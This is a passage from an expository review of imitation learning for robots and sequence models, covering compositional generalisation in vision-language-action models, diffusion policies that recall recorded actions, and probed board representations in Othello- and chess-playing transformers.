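One might expect vision-language-action models to combine elements more easily, because they start from networks that have learned from a vast range of images and text. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, fine-tuned three of them to pick up a coloured cube and put it on a coloured plate. There were four colours of each, and the cube and plate always matched in the demonstrations. The team then asked for the 12 pairs that did not match. A harder version with two colours added a button to press. The table gives success rates in per cent:

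| Model | Matching pairs | New pairs | New pairs with CRAFT | New three-step tasks | New three-step tasks with CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100 | 8.4 | 84.2 | 0.7 | 62.6 |
| π0 | 100 | 2.8 | 64.3 | 0.3 | 40.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.8 | 1.1 | 72.1 | 1.1 | 31.9 |

On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at matching pairs but only 9 of 60 at new pairs. When told to put the blue cube on the green plate, it picked up the correct cube but put it on the blue plate. Changing fewer of the model's parameters during fine-tuning raised π0.5's success on new pairs in simulation to 46.3 per cent, but did little for the other two models.

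CRAFT, the team's remedy, trains the model to encode the required skill separately from the scene. Suppose an image shows the robot carrying a yellow cube towards the yellow plate, and the instruction is changed to say "green plate". The right action for this case was never recorded, but there is a recording of the robot putting a green cube on the green plate. CRAFT combines the skill encoding from the altered example with the scene encoding from the real recording, and trains the network to predict the recorded action from both. The encoding of "put it on the green plate" then has to work whichever cube the robot holds.

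CRAFT also uses altered instructions that change only a later step, so the current action should stay the same. π0.5 succeeded on 0.4 per cent of new pairs with only these instructions, 14.7 per cent with only the instructions that change the current step, and 84.2 per cent with both. The demonstrations were unchanged, which means that much of the original failure came from what the network had learned from them.

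The method assumes that the steps always come in the same order and that the demonstrations include every skill. Even so, the best model failed on more than a third of the new three-step tasks, and the worst failed on about two thirds.

In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined which part of the behaviour breaks down by changing one thing at a time in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The five models they tested succeeded on 86 to 98 per cent of the original tasks. Success fell to between 5 and 40.5 per cent with a different familiar destination, between 1.5 and 25 per cent with a different familiar object to handle, and between 0 and 41 per cent when a familiar task moved to another scene. π0.5 did best in all three tests.

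The models usually went to the wrong place. In one experiment, software moved the robot's hand near the right object, to a position from which the demonstrators had started their grasps, then let π0.5 continue unaided. On eight recombined tasks, the share of successful grasps rose from 64.5 to 95.8 per cent.

The team's full method, ReGuide, also detects mistakes and guides the hand again after them. It raised π0.5's average success from 39 to 94.5 per cent on tests that included some unfamiliar objects. To check that the model was still contributing, the team replaced its actions with a standard movement that lowered and closed the gripper once the hand had arrived. Success fell to 38.1 per cent. The model had kept a usable grasping skill but was applying it to the wrong object, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning results.

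ReGuide needs another system to identify the object and report its position. The 94.5 per cent result relied on exact positions from the simulator, and estimating them from camera images reduced it to 87.5 per cent. ReGuide also can't make a model perform a grasp it hasn't learned. Two other models using ReGuide succeeded with a moka pot only twice in 50 attempts, compared with 49 times for π0.5.

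Differences in training may explain why the models in these two studies failed while π0.7 could follow some instructions that went against its training data. Those models were fine-tuned on a small set of fixed combinations, which made it easy to ignore part of the instruction. π0.7 was trained on a much wider mixture and did its tasks without such fine-tuning. Ai and colleagues describe "strong signs of compositional generalization" in their paper and "first signs" of it in their announcement.

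New sequences of skills are harder still. *RoboCoach* (2026) tested four long tasks that combined familiar skills in unfamiliar orders or groupings, with 20 real-robot trials of each. A system with separate experts for the skills succeeded in 35 per cent of trials on average, while a single vision-language-action model never succeeded. The system with separate experts succeeded in 65 per cent of trials at setting a table and then making tea, but in only 15 per cent at pressing a green button and pulling a lamp cord.

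### Joining parts of different demonstrations

A learner may also need to join the start of one demonstration to the end of another. Suppose one demonstration goes from A through a junction W to B, and another goes from C through W to D. Together they show how to get from A to D, but neither goes the whole way. With 100 demonstrations that all pass through W, there are 10,000 ways to pair a start with an end, and the data contains only 100 of them.

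Goal-conditioned cloning trains a policy π(a | s, g) that receives the current situation s and a goal g. For each recorded action, training uses a later situation from the same demonstration as the goal. If demonstrations that pass through A later reach W and B but never D, the policy learns what to do at A when the goal is W or B, but not when it is D.

Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, define the resulting gap, following earlier work by Ghugare and colleagues. Let βⱼ be the policy of demonstrator j, and let β be a mixture that acts in each situation like one of the demonstrators who went there:

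β(a | s) = Σⱼ p(j | s) βⱼ(a | s)

Here p(j | s) is the probability that a visit to s in the data came from demonstrator j. At W, this mixture can switch from the first demonstrator's route to the second's, so it sometimes gets from A to D. If u(s, g) is the learner's success rate at reaching g from s, the gap is

gap = Eⱼ[u(s, g) when βⱼ leads from s to g] − E[u(s, g) when β leads from s to g]

The first average covers pairs of starts and goals within one demonstrator's runs, and the second also includes pairs that require switching routes. Training optimises the policy only for pairs within one demonstrator's runs. If a pair such as A and D never occurs in training, the policy's behaviour on it doesn't affect the loss. A policy that fits the training data perfectly can therefore still do badly on the second average, and adding demonstrations that each stay on one route doesn't help.

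The right first move from A is the same whether the goal is W or D. The policy would make that move when the goal is D if the network encoded D as a goal much like it encodes W. The two encodings can't be identical, though, because the robot must continue past W when the goal is D.

Lawson and colleagues try to produce such encodings by training the network to predict its own future representations. If φ(s) is the encoding of a situation and ψ is a predictor, the extra loss, which they call BYOL-γ, is

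L = E[ f(ψ(φ(sₜ)), φ(sₜ₊ₖ)) ]

where f measures the prediction error and training treats the target φ(sₜ₊ₖ) as fixed. The number of steps ahead, k, is random, with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹ and an average of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the network predicts 100 steps ahead on average. Training adds this loss, with a chosen weight, to the usual cloning loss.

Under restrictive assumptions, including a finite number of situations and movements that are equally likely in both directions, they prove that the encoding approximates the successor representation. This is a table of how often each situation is likely to follow each other one, with later visits counting for less:

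M(s, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ₊₁ = s′ | s₀ = s)

The prediction targets still come from within single demonstrations, but W appears in both routes, so its encoding has to help predict D as well as B. A competing method, contrastive learning, also trains the network to push apart the encodings of situations from different demonstrations, which makes the demonstrations harder to join.

The team tested this on simulated robots in mazes. Each recorded run covered at most four maze cells, while the tests required longer routes. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the eight tasks. The method in the last column shapes the encoding with temporal-difference learning, which can explicitly pass information between runs.

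| Task | Cloning | With BYOL-γ | With temporal differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 45 | 58 | 64 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 3 | 19 | 23 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 29 | 51 | 42 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, from images | 24 | 26 | 29 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 26 | 35 | 32 |

Predicting only one step ahead was no better on average than plain cloning, so the longer predictions matter. Changing the policies' representations extended what they could do without new demonstrations. Some of the gains are modest, however, and the team chose the best weight for the extra loss separately for each task.

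Lawson and colleagues also tested a giant maze, where reaching the most distant goals can require joining about eight runs. No method reached those goals, but success declined most slowly with distance under BYOL-γ. The improvement was also small when the robot had to work from images, as most real robots do.

### Predicting where to go before choosing an action

Predictive inverse dynamics models divide the problem differently. One part of the model predicts a plausible future situation s′, and another, the inverse dynamics model, works out which action leads towards it. Averaged over possible futures, the policy is

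π(a | s) = Σ p(s′ | s) q(a | s, s′)

where p is the predictor and q the inverse dynamics model. When some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a predicted future on the left settles which action to take.

Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* reports that these models can need far fewer human demonstrations than plain cloning. To do equally well, cloning needed two to five times as many demonstrations in a simple two-dimensional game and 66 per cent more in Bleeding Edge, a three-dimensional video game. On one Bleeding Edge task, the inverse dynamics model succeeded 85 per cent of the time with 15 demonstrations, while cloning levelled off at about 60 per cent.

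These experiments tested how much data the model needs for demonstrated tasks, not whether it can join parts of different demonstrations. In principle, the design should also help with joining them. The first step from A towards W is the same whatever the final goal, so the inverse dynamics model can learn it from any demonstration that includes that step. But the predictor must still propose going through W to reach D, and if it learned only from the original demonstrations, it has the same gap as goal-conditioned cloning.

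A predictor with other sources of data may be able to fill that gap. For example, π0.7 needed a picture-generating model, trained partly on web images and videos, to move food from the microwave to the fridge. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 trained much faster with such pictures, because it then only had to work out which actions lead from the current image to the next one. They included the pictures in only a quarter of the training examples.

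A bad prediction can send the robot towards the wrong future state, even if the inverse dynamics model is accurate. Microsoft notes that when predictions become too unreliable, the method does worse than plain behaviour cloning.

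## Grasping a cup: recalled actions or general skill

A robot that picks up a cup from a new place may have worked out a new movement, or it may have replayed a recorded one that was close enough. Its success rate doesn't show which happened. Researchers have examined this question most closely in diffusion policies, which *RecallFlow* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes as a standard choice for robots that learn from camera images.

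### From noise to an action chunk

A diffusion policy learns to act by learning to remove noise. For each training example, software takes a recorded action chunk a₀ and the camera images o that go with it, and mixes the chunk with random numbers ε:

aₖ = αₖa₀ + σₖε

At the lowest noise level k, α is close to 1 and σ is close to 0, so the chunk is nearly intact. At the highest level, hardly anything but noise is left. The network receives the noisy chunk, the images and the noise level, and predicts the noise. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, write the loss as

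L = E‖ε − ε_θ(aₖ, o, k)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean chunk, so predicting one amounts to predicting the other.

When the robot acts, there is no recorded chunk to start from, so the policy builds one:

1. Encode the current camera images.
2. Fill a chunk with random numbers.
3. Predict the noise in the chunk and remove some of it.
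4. Repeat the third step at lower and lower noise levels until the chunk is clean.
5. Carry out some or all of the chunk, take new images and start again.

The diffusion policy in *RoboMME* (2026), a benchmark for robot memory, uses two cameras and 100 rounds of noise removal to produce a chunk of 16 actions.

Suppose drivers pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or the right (+1) equally often. The best estimate of the clean action from a noisy action a is then tanh(αa/σ²). For a = 0.2, the estimate is 0.19 under heavy noise (α = 0.6, σ = 0.8), close to 0, the useless average of the two routes. It rises to 0.42 with less noise (α = 0.8, σ = 0.6) and above 0.99 with very little (α = 0.98, σ = 0.2). Over repeated rounds of denoising, the estimate therefore barely favours one side at first and later settles on it. A different random start could lead to the other side.

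The same arithmetic explains why such a policy might memorise. If the training data contains chunks a¹, a², … for one observation, the estimate that minimises the loss is a weighted average of them,

â₀ = Σᵢ wᵢaⁱ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖aₖ − αₖaⁱ‖² / 2σₖ²)

As σ shrinks, nearly all the weight moves to the nearest recorded chunk, so a network that minimised the loss exactly would output a recorded chunk for any training image. The loss doesn't determine the output for a new image. That output depends on how the network relates the new image to its training images.

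### Thirty cup positions

Diffusion policies typically have over 100 million parameters and learn from 50 to 200 demonstrations. Engineers usually train them until the loss is low on the training data but high on held-out data, which is normally a sign that the model will do badly in use. To explain why the robots do well anyway, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that the policy memorises its training actions and, when it acts, recalls the ones paired with the training images most similar to the current one.

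A diffusion policy was trained to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, one for each of 30 evenly spaced cup positions. The positions left an empty square in the middle of the workspace. Because each position had only one demonstration, the data never showed two different ways to reach a cup in the same place. One camera had a fixed view of the scene and another was on the robot's wrist.

After checking that the policy could repeat the 30 demonstrations, they tried four kinds of change:

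| Test | What a policy that generalised should do |
|---|---|
| Cup placed between training positions | Blend the neighbouring movements |
| Cup moved slowly across the empty square | Blend them, less accurately in the middle |
| Cup moved gradually out of the fixed camera's view | Get steadily worse |
| Extra objects, different lighting, or a picture of a cat or dog instead of the fixed camera's view | Get worse as the change gets larger, and move erratically when shown the animals |

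In every test, the policy reproduced one of its training sequences almost exactly. When the cup was between training positions, the arm followed the recording for one of the four neighbouring positions.

To measure this, He and colleagues defined a similarity score

S = 1 − d(r, 1) / d(1, 2)

where d(r, 1) is the average distance between the robot's path and the closest recorded path, and d(1, 2) is the distance between that recorded path and the second closest. If the two recorded paths are 40 millimetres apart and the robot stays within 1 millimetre of the first on average, the score is 0.975. A path midway between them would score 0.5. Even with distracting objects in view, the score for the closest recording stayed near 1, while the corresponding score for the second closest was near 0.

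The score measures whether a movement is a copy, but it doesn't measure whether the movement suits the situation. Across seven altered scenes, the policy picked the right recording in five and the wrong one in two. Given very unfamiliar images, it tended to repeat one or two particular recordings. The cat and dog pictures replaced only the fixed camera's view, so the wrist camera may still have supplied useful information.

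### An explicit lookup table

If a diffusion policy works by recall, a program that only looks up recordings should do as well. He and colleagues built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). It has an encoder φ, based on a network already trained to recognise photographs, which turns each observation into a list of numbers. Further training makes two altered versions of the same observation have similar encodings, and pushes the encodings of different observations apart. ALT stores the encoding of every moment in the demonstrations along with the actions that followed. When the robot acts, ALT finds the stored moment

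j* = the j that maximises cos(φ(o), φ(oⱼ))

and carries out the actions recorded there. The cosine is 1 when two encodings point in the same direction.

For comparison, the team also tested a lookup table that compared raw images pixel by pixel. The success rates are for real grasps with the cup in familiar positions:

| Policy | Success | Time to choose actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel lookup | 63.3 per cent | 0.09 seconds |
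| Diffusion policy | 100 per cent | 2.65 seconds |
| ALT | 100 per cent | 0.009 seconds |

ALT matched the diffusion policy while taking 0.34% as long and using less than 1% of the memory. It can also flag an observation as unfamiliar when its best match falls below a chosen similarity threshold. The results depend heavily on that threshold: one version flagged all seven altered scenes at 0.9, but only two at 0.75.

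### How recall can look like skill

A robot that only looks up recorded actions can handle situations missing from its table if it repeats the lookup often enough. Suppose its gripper has to line up with a cup, and the table has entries for offsets of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 centimetres. In each, the demonstrator moved the gripper halfway back to the centre. A gripper that starts 3.3 centimetres off is closest to the entry for 4, so it moves 2 centimetres and ends up 1.3 off. The closest entry is now 2, so it moves another centimetre, to 0.3. The closest entry is then 0, and the gripper stops.

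No demonstration started at 3.3 centimetres, and the robot made only movements that were in the table. Yet from any start up to 5 centimetres away, it ends within 1 centimetre of the centre. It would also correct its path if it were knocked off course. Both results depend on recorded corrections on each side of the cup, so a lookup table needs local coverage as much as any other policy does.

The cup policy relied less on such switching, since its whole path usually followed a single recording. If the cup were between training positions, success would then depend on how much error the gripper can tolerate. With or without switching, recall works well when the gaps between recordings are small compared with the error the task allows.

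A lookup table generalises through the way it picks the closest recording. A shadow across the table can change thousands of pixels without affecting the right grasp, while moving the cup slightly changes few pixels but does affect it. The pixel lookup and ALT had the same recorded actions to choose from, but ALT succeeded far more often because its encoder better captured the differences that matter. This fits Lin and colleagues' pouring task, where success also depended on the encoder's training. The cup experiment is therefore consistent with the view that representations let behaviour transfer to new situations, but it suggests that in small datasets this mostly happens through the selection of an old action.

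Training on so few examples does not always lead to memorising. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the conference version of the study, compares three policies trained on the same data. The diffusion policy recalled recorded actions and coped surprisingly well with altered scenes. ACT, which also predicts action chunks but uses a different method, blended recorded actions and was brittle when the scene changed. GR00T, a general robot model with extensive earlier training, also blended actions but coped with the changes. However, slides by He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe it as both blending and recalling actions in unfamiliar scenes.

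### The same network without the generator

Researchers had often credited diffusion policies' success to their ability to represent several alternative actions. A regression policy trained with squared-error loss has a single output, so it would average those alternatives. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on 28 common behaviour-cloning benchmarks.

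They used flow policies, which are close relatives of diffusion policies. With a for the recorded action and z for random noise, a flow policy trains on mixtures

Iₜ = ta + (1 − t)z

for t between 0 and 1, and learns the direction a − z that leads from noise to action. When it acts, it follows the predicted direction in nine steps. To make a regression policy with exactly the same network, the team set the noise and t to zero and had the network predict the action directly. Earlier comparisons had often given the generative policy a more modern network as well.

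Without this advantage, flow policies did more than 5 per cent better on only a few tasks, which needed high precision. The choice of network and the length of the action chunk usually mattered more. The team also fine-tuned flow and regression versions of π0 on the LIBERO tasks. On the ten long tasks, the hardest group, the flow version succeeded 81.6 per cent of the time and the regression version 78.0 per cent.

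The team ran three further tests to look for alternative actions in cases where flow policies did have an advantage or where people expected one. First, they drew many actions from the policy in ambiguous situations, such as facing a T-shaped block that it could go round on either side. The actions formed one cluster instead of two. Second, they had the robot carry out the average of 64 sampled actions. The average would have been a bad action if the samples had included both left and right turns, but success on Tool Hang, the precise assembly task, fell only from 80 to 76 per cent.

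Finally, they replaced the human demonstrations of Tool Hang with successful runs of a flow policy that always acted the same way in the same situation. Averaged over three networks, the flow policy still beat regression, 72 to 64 per cent, but the gap was only 8 points, compared with 20 on the human data (78 to 58). Variation in how people act may therefore explain part of the advantage, although the new demonstrations also differ from the human ones in other ways.

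Pan and colleagues think the data rarely show different actions for the same observation because observations have many dimensions and demonstrations are few. Two people may pass the block on different sides, but the recorded situations will also differ slightly. A network can fit both demonstrations by turning left in one situation and right in the other, without representing a choice. In a simulated kitchen where people did four chores in various orders, regression policies produced about as wide a range of orders as flow policies did.

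The repeated calculation also doesn't seem to let a flow policy react more sharply to small changes in what it observes. Suppose the actions for a given observation form a single bell-shaped cluster with variance 1/κ. The team proves that if the predicted direction changes by at most L per unit of change in the observation, the final action changes by at most L√(1 + 1/κ). With a variance of 0.25, this limit is only 12 per cent above L. In the team's measurements, the regression policies were more sensitive than the flow policies.

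### Two steps and a little noise

To find out what does help on the precise tasks, Pan and colleagues took flow policies apart. One ingredient is iterative computation, in which the network makes a first guess and then improves it, with a training target for every step. Another is the noise in the training inputs. They combined the two in a minimal iterative policy (MIP), which makes no attempt to learn a distribution. Its loss is

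L = E[ ‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖² ]

where the inputs to π are the observation, a draft of the action and a number that marks the step. The first term trains the network to guess the action from the observation alone. The second trains it to recover the action from the observation and a noisy draft. When the robot acts, the network makes a first guess â and then outputs π(o, 0.9â, 0.9), with no randomness at all.

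The table gives average success rates on Tool Hang for one type of network:

| Policy | Noise in training | Steps when acting | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | no | 1 | 46 |
| Noise only | yes | 1 | 54 |
| Second step only | no | 2 | 33 |
| MIP | yes | 2 | 74 |
| Flow | yes | 9 | 66 |

Neither ingredient helped much alone, and adding a second step without noise made the policy worse than plain regression. The first step also needs its own target, since removing that target from MIP lowered success from 80 to 42 per cent, averaged over three networks.

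The second step needs noise in its input. If that input were exactly 0.9a, the network could get a perfect training score by dividing by 0.9 and ignoring the camera. When the robot acted, the second step would then repeat any mistake in the first guess. Noise makes the draft unreliable, so the network has to check it against the observation and learns to correct an inaccurate first guess. Pan and colleagues compare this to adding noise to demonstrations, as in DART.

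### Plausible actions in unfamiliar situations

MIP and flow policies didn't predict held-out human actions more accurately than regression policies. Going from one step to three in one flow policy raised success on Tool Hang from 6 to 72 per cent, but only reduced the error on held-out actions from 0.093 to 0.092. The improvement in success must come mainly from situations that the robot reaches through its own errors.

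Pan and colleagues therefore disturbed recorded runs slightly and examined what each policy did next. For each disturbed situation, they found the nearest recorded situations and collected the demonstrators' actions there as the columns of a matrix A. They then measured how far the policy's action a was from any weighted combination of those actions:

min over c of ‖a − Ac‖

A small distance means the policy still produces the kind of movement people make in similar situations. Pan and colleagues call this manifold adherence, because the plausible actions form a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible actions. Suppose the neighbouring demonstrators moved the gripper by (2, 1) and (4, 2), which point in the same direction. A policy that moves it by (3, 1.5) has a distance of zero, and one that moves it by (3, 2.5) has a distance of about 0.9.

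MIP and flow policies stayed closer than the others to the kinds of movement the demonstrators made. The team conjectures that in precise tasks, errors in some directions do far more harm than errors in others, and that staying close to these kinds of movement avoids the harmful errors. They don't know why iteration has this effect, but their analysis of a simple linear model ruled out one candidate explanation.

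However, the weights c can be any size, so a movement of (20, 10) in the example would also have a distance of zero, although it is far too large. A policy that replayed the action from the nearest recorded situation would get a perfect result too. Manifold adherence therefore can't distinguish recall from skill, and it isn't enough to make a policy succeed.

### Where looking up actions fails

Pan and colleagues also tested the lookup explanation directly. On Tool Hang, they ran a policy that finds the five most similar recorded situations and averages their actions, giving more weight to closer ones. Its success depended on the length of the chunk it carried out:

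| Actions per chunk | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 12 |
| 32 | 2 |

Even the best result was far below regression's 58 per cent and flow's 78 per cent. Pan and colleagues accept that recall may be enough for simpler tasks, such as picking up a can, but conclude that it can't explain success at precise tasks.

This conflicts with He and colleagues' claim that diffusion policies recall actions with almost no generalisation, but less than it seems to. The 12 per cent comes from a version of Tool Hang in which the policy receives exact positions instead of images, and the lookup used ordinary distances between those positions. In the cup experiment, a lookup with a crude distance measure also did much worse than one with a learned encoder. A better measure might raise the Tool Hang figure, though a lookup table cannot supply a correction finer than any it contains.

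The two studies also measured different things. The score used by He and colleagues averages over a whole path, so a small adjustment at the end barely changes it. With recordings 40 millimetres apart, a path that is 2 millimetres from the nearest one still scores 0.95. A 2-millimetre difference doesn't matter when grasping a cup, but it could determine whether a part fits into a hole. A policy that recalls the broad movement and computes the last correction would produce both sets of results.

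The studies agree about the older explanation. He and colleagues attribute the variety in a diffusion policy's behaviour to slight randomness in which recording it recalls, and Pan and colleagues found no distinct alternatives in the situations they examined. Both also found that error on held-out demonstrations poorly predicts how well the robot will act.

### Larger datasets and longer training

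It is uncertain how far either account applies to large datasets. To illustrate this, He and colleagues trained networks to generate points on the outline of a star. A network with about 9.5 million parameters reproduced its training points when trained on 3,000 of them, but drew the whole outline when trained on 100,000. A network with only about 400 parameters drew something like a hexagon even with 100,000 points. He and colleagues expect ALT to scale poorly and robot policies to generalise more as datasets grow. GR00T's blending of actions is consistent with this.

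Pan and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for large-scale pretraining, and how often situations allow distinct valid actions when one policy learns many tasks. Their test with π0 doesn't settle this, because they turned it into a regression policy only after it had trained as a flow model.

Later work suggests that a single policy can shift from general skill to recalled actions during training. Sun and colleagues trained two diffusion policies on a simulated threading task, each with its own 200 demonstrations, and kept 600 more for testing. They gave both policies the same test images and starting noise. The policies should have chosen similar actions if they had learned a general skill, but different ones if each had memorised its own data. Their actions grew more alike early in training and then diverged. As training went on, each policy's actions also moved closer to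 those in its own training set.

In the late stage, a policy can get worse at difficult starts even as its average success rises. If q is the chance of success from a given starting position, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Suppose a policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time from easy starts and 10 per cent from hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its average is 50 per cent, and in ten attempts it succeeds at least once from about 83 per cent of starts. If further training changes the rates to 100 and 2 per cent, the average rises to 51 per cent, but the figure for ten attempts falls to about 59. Sun and colleagues found this pattern in simulated tasks, where average success kept improving or levelled off while the policy lost its occasional successes from difficult starts. The error in removing small amounts of noise also rose most for observations with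 few similar training examples.

These results qualify the idea that overfitting is good for robots. Sun and colleagues used 680 demonstrations to train a real arm to push a T-shaped block, and compared the policy from the 46th pass through the data with the one from the 200th. The earlier policy did 10 per cent better on single attempts and 20 per cent better when a success in any of five attempts counted, though the test had only 20 starting positions.

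They also delayed the memorising without new demonstrations. They trained a second network to generate matching pairs of observations and actions, and sampled from it around when it began to copy its own training data. A policy trained on equal amounts of real and generated data kept succeeding from difficult starts in simulation, and its average success was at least as high as before.

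## Board games and street maps: what a sequence model represents

In a board game or a street grid, a short program can compute the true position after every move, so researchers can compare that position with what a network has encoded. Robot experiments rarely allow this comparison, because nobody can write down the correct encoding of a real scene such as a kitchen. Several groups have therefore trained networks only to predict the next move in recorded sequences, which is behaviour cloning with discrete actions, and then looked for a representation of the board or map inside them.

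### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows which squares have discs but not which player holds each one, since a disc can change colour many times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on such lists. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it treats each square as a word. It received neither the rules nor information about which squares are neighbours. One version learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games between people. On new games, the random-game version's top prediction was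 illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

To check that the network wasn't replaying recorded games, the team trained a network on 20 million new random games in which Black never opened on the square C5. Black has four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of the game tree, the branching diagram of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

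The network can't have memorised sequences it was never trained on. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some boards from the missing quarter may have occurred in training. Small patterns, such as one white disc between two black ones, also occur in every part of the tree. The test therefore resembles the kitchen tasks in which the data contained every element but few of the combinations.

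### Reading the board and editing it

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as the colour of the disc on E6, from a network's internal activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next). The network stays fixed during this training. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and turns these sums into probabilities.

Linear probes trained on Othello-GPT to classify each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Probes with one extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent on the version trained on random games and 9.4 per cent on the version trained on championship games. The extra layer might let a probe compute the board itself, so the researchers also tried these probes on a network with random parameters. The error rate on that network stayed above 25 per cent, so most of the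 information about the board came from Othello-GPT's training.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes do work if they are trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and no weighted sum of the disc's label and whose turn it is can express that condition.

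A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. An intervention tests this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Let x be the activations, p(x) the board that the probe reads from them, and B′ the board the researchers want it to read. They repeatedly apply

x ← x − α ∂ℓ(p(x), B′)/∂x

where ℓ is the probe's loss and α a step size. Only the activations change, not the network's parameters. Li and colleagues edited several layers in turn, because later layers could otherwise restore the original board from information the edit had missed. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from.

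The team changed one square in each of 2,000 positions and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Legal play could produce only half of the edited boards. The team counted each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors for the possible boards and 2.59 for the impossible ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

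The impossible boards are good evidence for the representation explanation. No set of legal games could include them, but the network's moves still followed the rules after its internal board was changed. However, each edit altered only one square, so most of the patterns around it had probably appeared in training.

### Cloning human chess players

These edits worked on the network trained on random games. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that attempts to make them on the network trained on championship games gave poor results. He suspected that there were too few championship games, so he trained networks on the plain text of 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, one character at a time.

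The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. It scored 64 per cent against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, counting draws as half a win. That setting is rated about 1300 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. All 100 games in a sample had diverged from every training game by the tenth turn.

Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with 75 per cent on an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the network's internal board to delete a piece that the network was about to move. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal without that piece from 40.5 to 92 per cent. Training on enough human games can therefore also produce an internal board that affects the network's moves.

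When each game began with 20 random moves, the network's score against Stockfish fell from 69.6 to 16.7 per cent. Part of the drop came from the network imitating weak players, rather than from an inability to play outside the range of its data. In human games, absurd openings usually come from weak players, so the most likely continuation is also weak. A probe for the players' skill classified 99.4 per cent of the randomly opened games as low-skill.

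Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for weak players, and added the difference to the activations while the network played. This raised its score after random openings to 43.2 per cent, reversing half of the drop those openings had caused, without any new training. In Leo Gao's terms, the clone had inferred the demonstrators' skill, which was hidden from it, and played accordingly. The quality labels in π0.7's training data serve a similar purpose.

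Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence* that a network trained on human games sometimes played better than anyone in its training data with low-temperature sampling, which favours the most probable moves. If a group of players each find the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise make different mistakes, the best move is the most common one. Always choosing the most common move therefore avoids mistakes that the players don't share.

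Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a network on positions excluded from its training data. The network received the board directly, so it didn't have to work out the position from a list of moves. The training positions came from human games on Lichess, but Stockfish supplied the move to copy in each one. The team removed every position that can arise only after a pawn has turned into another piece, such as one with three white queens. The table gives percentages.

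| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The network's grasp of the rules carried over much better than its ability to choose good moves. The low figure for shuffled starting positions exaggerates the difference, because many opening moves are about equally good. But in six-player tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. Another network of this kind, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), was rated 2054 at ordinary chess and 1539 at Chess960.

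Against opponents on Lichess, Mészáros and colleagues' network had almost the same rating in both games. They suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, which the shuffling makes useless.

### Valid directions through an impossible city

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a network keeps track of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full.

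They proposed a stricter test, based on the fact that if two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the same continuations are legal after both. A network that has recovered the position should therefore accept the same continuations after both sequences. They call this test compression, and a companion test checks whether the network tells different positions apart.

They applied these tests to taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start and a destination, followed by directions such as "N" or "SW". Three datasets used the same map but different routes: shortest paths, shortest paths with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, and random walks. They trained a separate transformer on each dataset.

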